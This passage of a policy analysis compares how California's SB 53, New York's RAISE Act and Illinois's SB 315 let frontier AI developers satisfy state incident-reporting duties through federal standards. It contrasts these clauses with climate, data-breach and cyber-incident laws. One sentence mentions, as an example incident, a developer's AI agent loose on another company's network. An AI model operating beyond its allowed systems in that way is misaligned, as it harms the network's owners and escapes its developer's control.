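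The federal report that companies most expected to reuse was one for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public. The SEC adopted a climate-disclosure rule in March 2024, but its emissions requirements were weaker than California's. They covered only larger public companies, applied only if the emissions were material to investors, and left out emissions from suppliers and customers, which SB 253 includes. A company could have reused its SEC figures in California, but it would have had to add the emissions missing from them.

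The rule never took effect. The SEC suspended it in April 2024 while courts considered several challenges, and in March 2025 the commission voted to stop defending it. Companies lost a possible way to meet California's requirements, but the requirements stayed the same because the state laws had set them independently and only offered federal filings as one way to comply.

SB 261 tells companies to follow the 2017 recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, an international group, "or any successor". The group disbanded in October 2023, the month Newsom signed the law. Companies could still follow the 2017 text, which the law identifies by date, or the international standards that had absorbed most of it. A company can keep using a dated document after its publisher disbands, at least for a report that the company writes and posts itself. Incident reports are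 different because a federal agency must still exist to receive them.

California's climate laws, SB 253 and SB 261, accept reports prepared for other governments, but this did not prevent a court challenge or delays in writing the rules. In November 2025 a federal appeals court temporarily blocked SB 261 while it considered business groups' claim that the law violated free speech, though it left SB 253 in force. The state has also been slow to finish the rules for both laws.

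The climate laws are a good guide to what a strict floor does, but not to how these clauses work under short deadlines. Companies have months to prepare a climate report on a known schedule, so they have time to compare two sets of rules. A developer whose AI agent is loose on another company's network has only days, so a single set of instructions is more useful to it. SB 53 also lets a developer comply with the federal standard instead of filing the state report, whereas the climate laws accept a report prepared under the other rules, which the state can then read.

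### New York's clause requires copies

New York's RAISE Act, signed in its amended form on 27 March 2026 and effective from 1 January 2027, contains an equivalence clause for incident reports. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a developer can meet the reporting duty by complying with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that New York's regulator has designated as "substantially equivalent" or stricter. The regulator is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already handles cyber incident reports from the companies it oversees.

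Much of New York's clause matches California's. The passage quoted by the insurance publisher IRMI in *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* treats a developer as compliant "to the extent that" it meets the designated standard, and failing to meet that standard violates the state act. The protection ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes the relevant regulation.

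New York also requires developers on the federal route to send the office copies of the incident reports that the federal standard requires, at the same time as they file them. SB 53's clause does not require copies. Cooley mentions New York's requirement and says that the mechanism "mirrors" California's approach, which is true of the designation and the declaration.

In the earlier example, Company A reported an injury a week late under a designated 72-hour standard, and California might never have found out. In New York, the company would have had to send one more email to give the state's office a copy the same day, and the office could have compared the dates.

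The duty to send copies covers only reports "required by such federal standards", so New York would receive nothing about an incident that the federal standard left out. If the office designated guidance saying that developers "should" report, a company might argue that the guidance required no report and so it owed no copy. That argument seems weak, because the company would already have violated the act by failing to meet the guidance. A federal rule that classified the reports would be a more serious obstacle, since a company could not lawfully send a classified document to a state office.

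New York's regulator also has more power to fix such problems. Cooley reports that the office has broad authority to write rules and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", whereas OES has no similar general power under SB 53. If a designation had a gap, New York could probably fill it by regulation, but OES would be more likely to need the Legislature to act.

### Illinois requires audits but no copies

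Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It was the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its equivalence clause is section 17, "Interoperability", in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*.

Like California, Illinois accepts federal laws, regulations and guidance that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" its own reporting requirements, even if they do not require reports to the state. The Illinois clause differs from California's in nearly every other way.

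Illinois sets more conditions than California. Both states require a federal document to be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but Illinois also requires that it be intended to do so in ways "substantially equivalent" to the state's act. The document must also require large developers to undergo independent audits of their risk assessments and their incident reporting. Federal guidance that copied SB 53's reporting section word for word would not qualify in Illinois because that section doesn't require audits. Its reporting deadline would also be too long, since Illinois gives developers 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

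The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security "shall" designate qualifying documents, in consultation with the state's Attorney General, whereas California's OES "may" designate them. The Illinois duty presumably begins when a federal document meets the conditions, since the agency can't designate a document that doesn't exist. A company could then ask a court to order a designation, which it could not do in California.

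The agency designates documents on its website rather than by regulation, and if one no longer qualifies, it issues "updated guidance documents" there. This could take days, compared with five months in the earlier example of a fairly quick revocation in California. But the public would have no guaranteed chance to point out gaps before a designation.

SB 53 treats a company that uses the federal reporting option as complying with its section on incident reporting. Illinois's law treats the company as complying with "this Act", which also covers safety frameworks, transparency reports and audits. Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois protection as covering the "corresponding" requirements. That is the sensible reading, because the protection applies only to the extent that the company meets the federal standard. But the clause doesn't contain the word "corresponding", so a company could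 argue that it no longer had to publish a transparency report.

The audit condition could make up for some of the missing reports, because an independent auditor reviewing a company's incident reporting might find a late report that Illinois had never seen. Under Illinois's own audit rules, the company must publish a redacted audit report and send it to the state. But a company on the federal route might claim that its protection covered that duty too, which could keep the finding from the state. An annual audit would also come too late to help with an incident in progress.

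Illinois legislators considered a much weaker kind of deference in the same session. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced by Senator Bill Cunningham in February, would have limited developers' liability for critical harms if they met certain conditions, such as publishing a safety protocol. A developer would have met those conditions by agreeing to be bound by EU safety requirements or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. This provision resembles what Lehane asked of Newsom in 2025. Under the act that Pritzker signed, deference instead depends on how the federal standard compares with the state's.

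### The clauses side by side

The table compares the clauses on three features. A floor is the minimum that the deferring law demands of the outside standard.

| Law | Floor | Whether the deferring government still gets the information | What applies if the outside standard disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Substantially equivalent or stricter reporting standards | Not guaranteed | Unclear until OES revokes the designation or the company withdraws |
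| California data-breach law | Complete compliance with one federal provision, and the state's own deadline | Yes, a sample copy for larger breaches | Presumably the state's format rules |
| CIRCIA exception | Similar information in a similar time | Yes, through agreements between agencies | The duty to report to CISA |
| SB 253 | All of the state's requirements | Yes, from the company | The state's requirements, as before |
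| SB 261 | Disclosures consistent with the state's | Yes, on the company's website | The state's requirements, or another accepted framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Substantially equivalent or stricter reporting standards | Yes, copies at the time of filing | Probably unclear until the office revokes its regulation or the company withdraws |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Substantially equivalent or stricter reporting standards, plus audits | Not guaranteed | Unclear, though the agency can update its website quickly |

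SB 53 sets a looser minimum standard than SB 253, which lets a company reuse a federal report only if it already contains everything California requires. Under SB 253's test, OES would have to reject a federal standard that was better than the state's in every important way but let a company call the FBI instead of the fire department in an emergency. Some looseness is reasonable if the state keeps a way to detect when it causes problems.

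Compared with the other laws, SB 53 is weakest at making sure the state receives the information. Five of the other six ensure that the deferring government still gets the report, a copy of it, or, in the data-breach law, at least a sample letter. They do this in different ways, and all five keep the benefit of preparing one document. It is therefore hard to argue that accepting a single federal report requires California to go without one. New York's act requires copies even though it covers the same sensitive incidents as SB 53. A defender of SB 53's clause therefore cannot easily argue that copying is suitable only for information meant for the public, as in the climate and data-breach laws, where secrecy is not a concern.

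The older laws also work better when the outside standard disappears. Their protection depends on whether a particular company has met or is subject to a particular rule, so it changes as soon as the rule does. Under the clauses in California and New York, protection also depends on an official designation, which can outlast the document it names. Designation does let a company know in advance that the state accepts the federal standard, but under SB 253 a company learns the state's position only if the state objects.

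None of these cases tests how officials would decide whether a federal AI standard is "substantially equivalent" when it is better in some ways and worse in others, which is the hardest question for OES. The Legislature made the data-breach comparison itself, CIRCIA's exception hasn't taken effect, and the SEC's rule failed before California had to compare anything with it. The climate-market findings on Québec and Ontario, described earlier, are better evidence.

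### Three states and one federal document

From January 2027, a developer could need designations from California, New York and Illinois before one federal report satisfied every state. A federal standard with a 15-day deadline might qualify in California, but New York and Illinois could not easily accept it because their deadlines are 72 hours. The developer would still have to report to those two states, and the federal route would save it one short California form.

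The July version of the FRONTIER Act would do better, as long as it left the state laws in place. Its 72-hour deadline starts at nearly the same point as Illinois's, and it requires yearly independent audits of large developers. If those audits covered incident reporting, all three states could probably designate it. Companies that want to file a single report therefore have some reason to support a fairly strict federal standard, because a weak one would qualify in fewer states.

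New York's rule might also help California. A developer whose model operates in New York will have to report to the state's office or, on the federal route, send it a copy. Cooley writes that the office may share reports with other governmental entities. If those include agencies in other states, the office could give OES a report that the developer had lawfully not sent to California. OES would have to ask New York for such an arrangement, and New York would be free to refuse. Illinois is less likely to help. The version of its act that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lists the legislature, the Governor, the federal government and "appropriate State agencies" as recipients, and "State" there almost certainly means Illinois.
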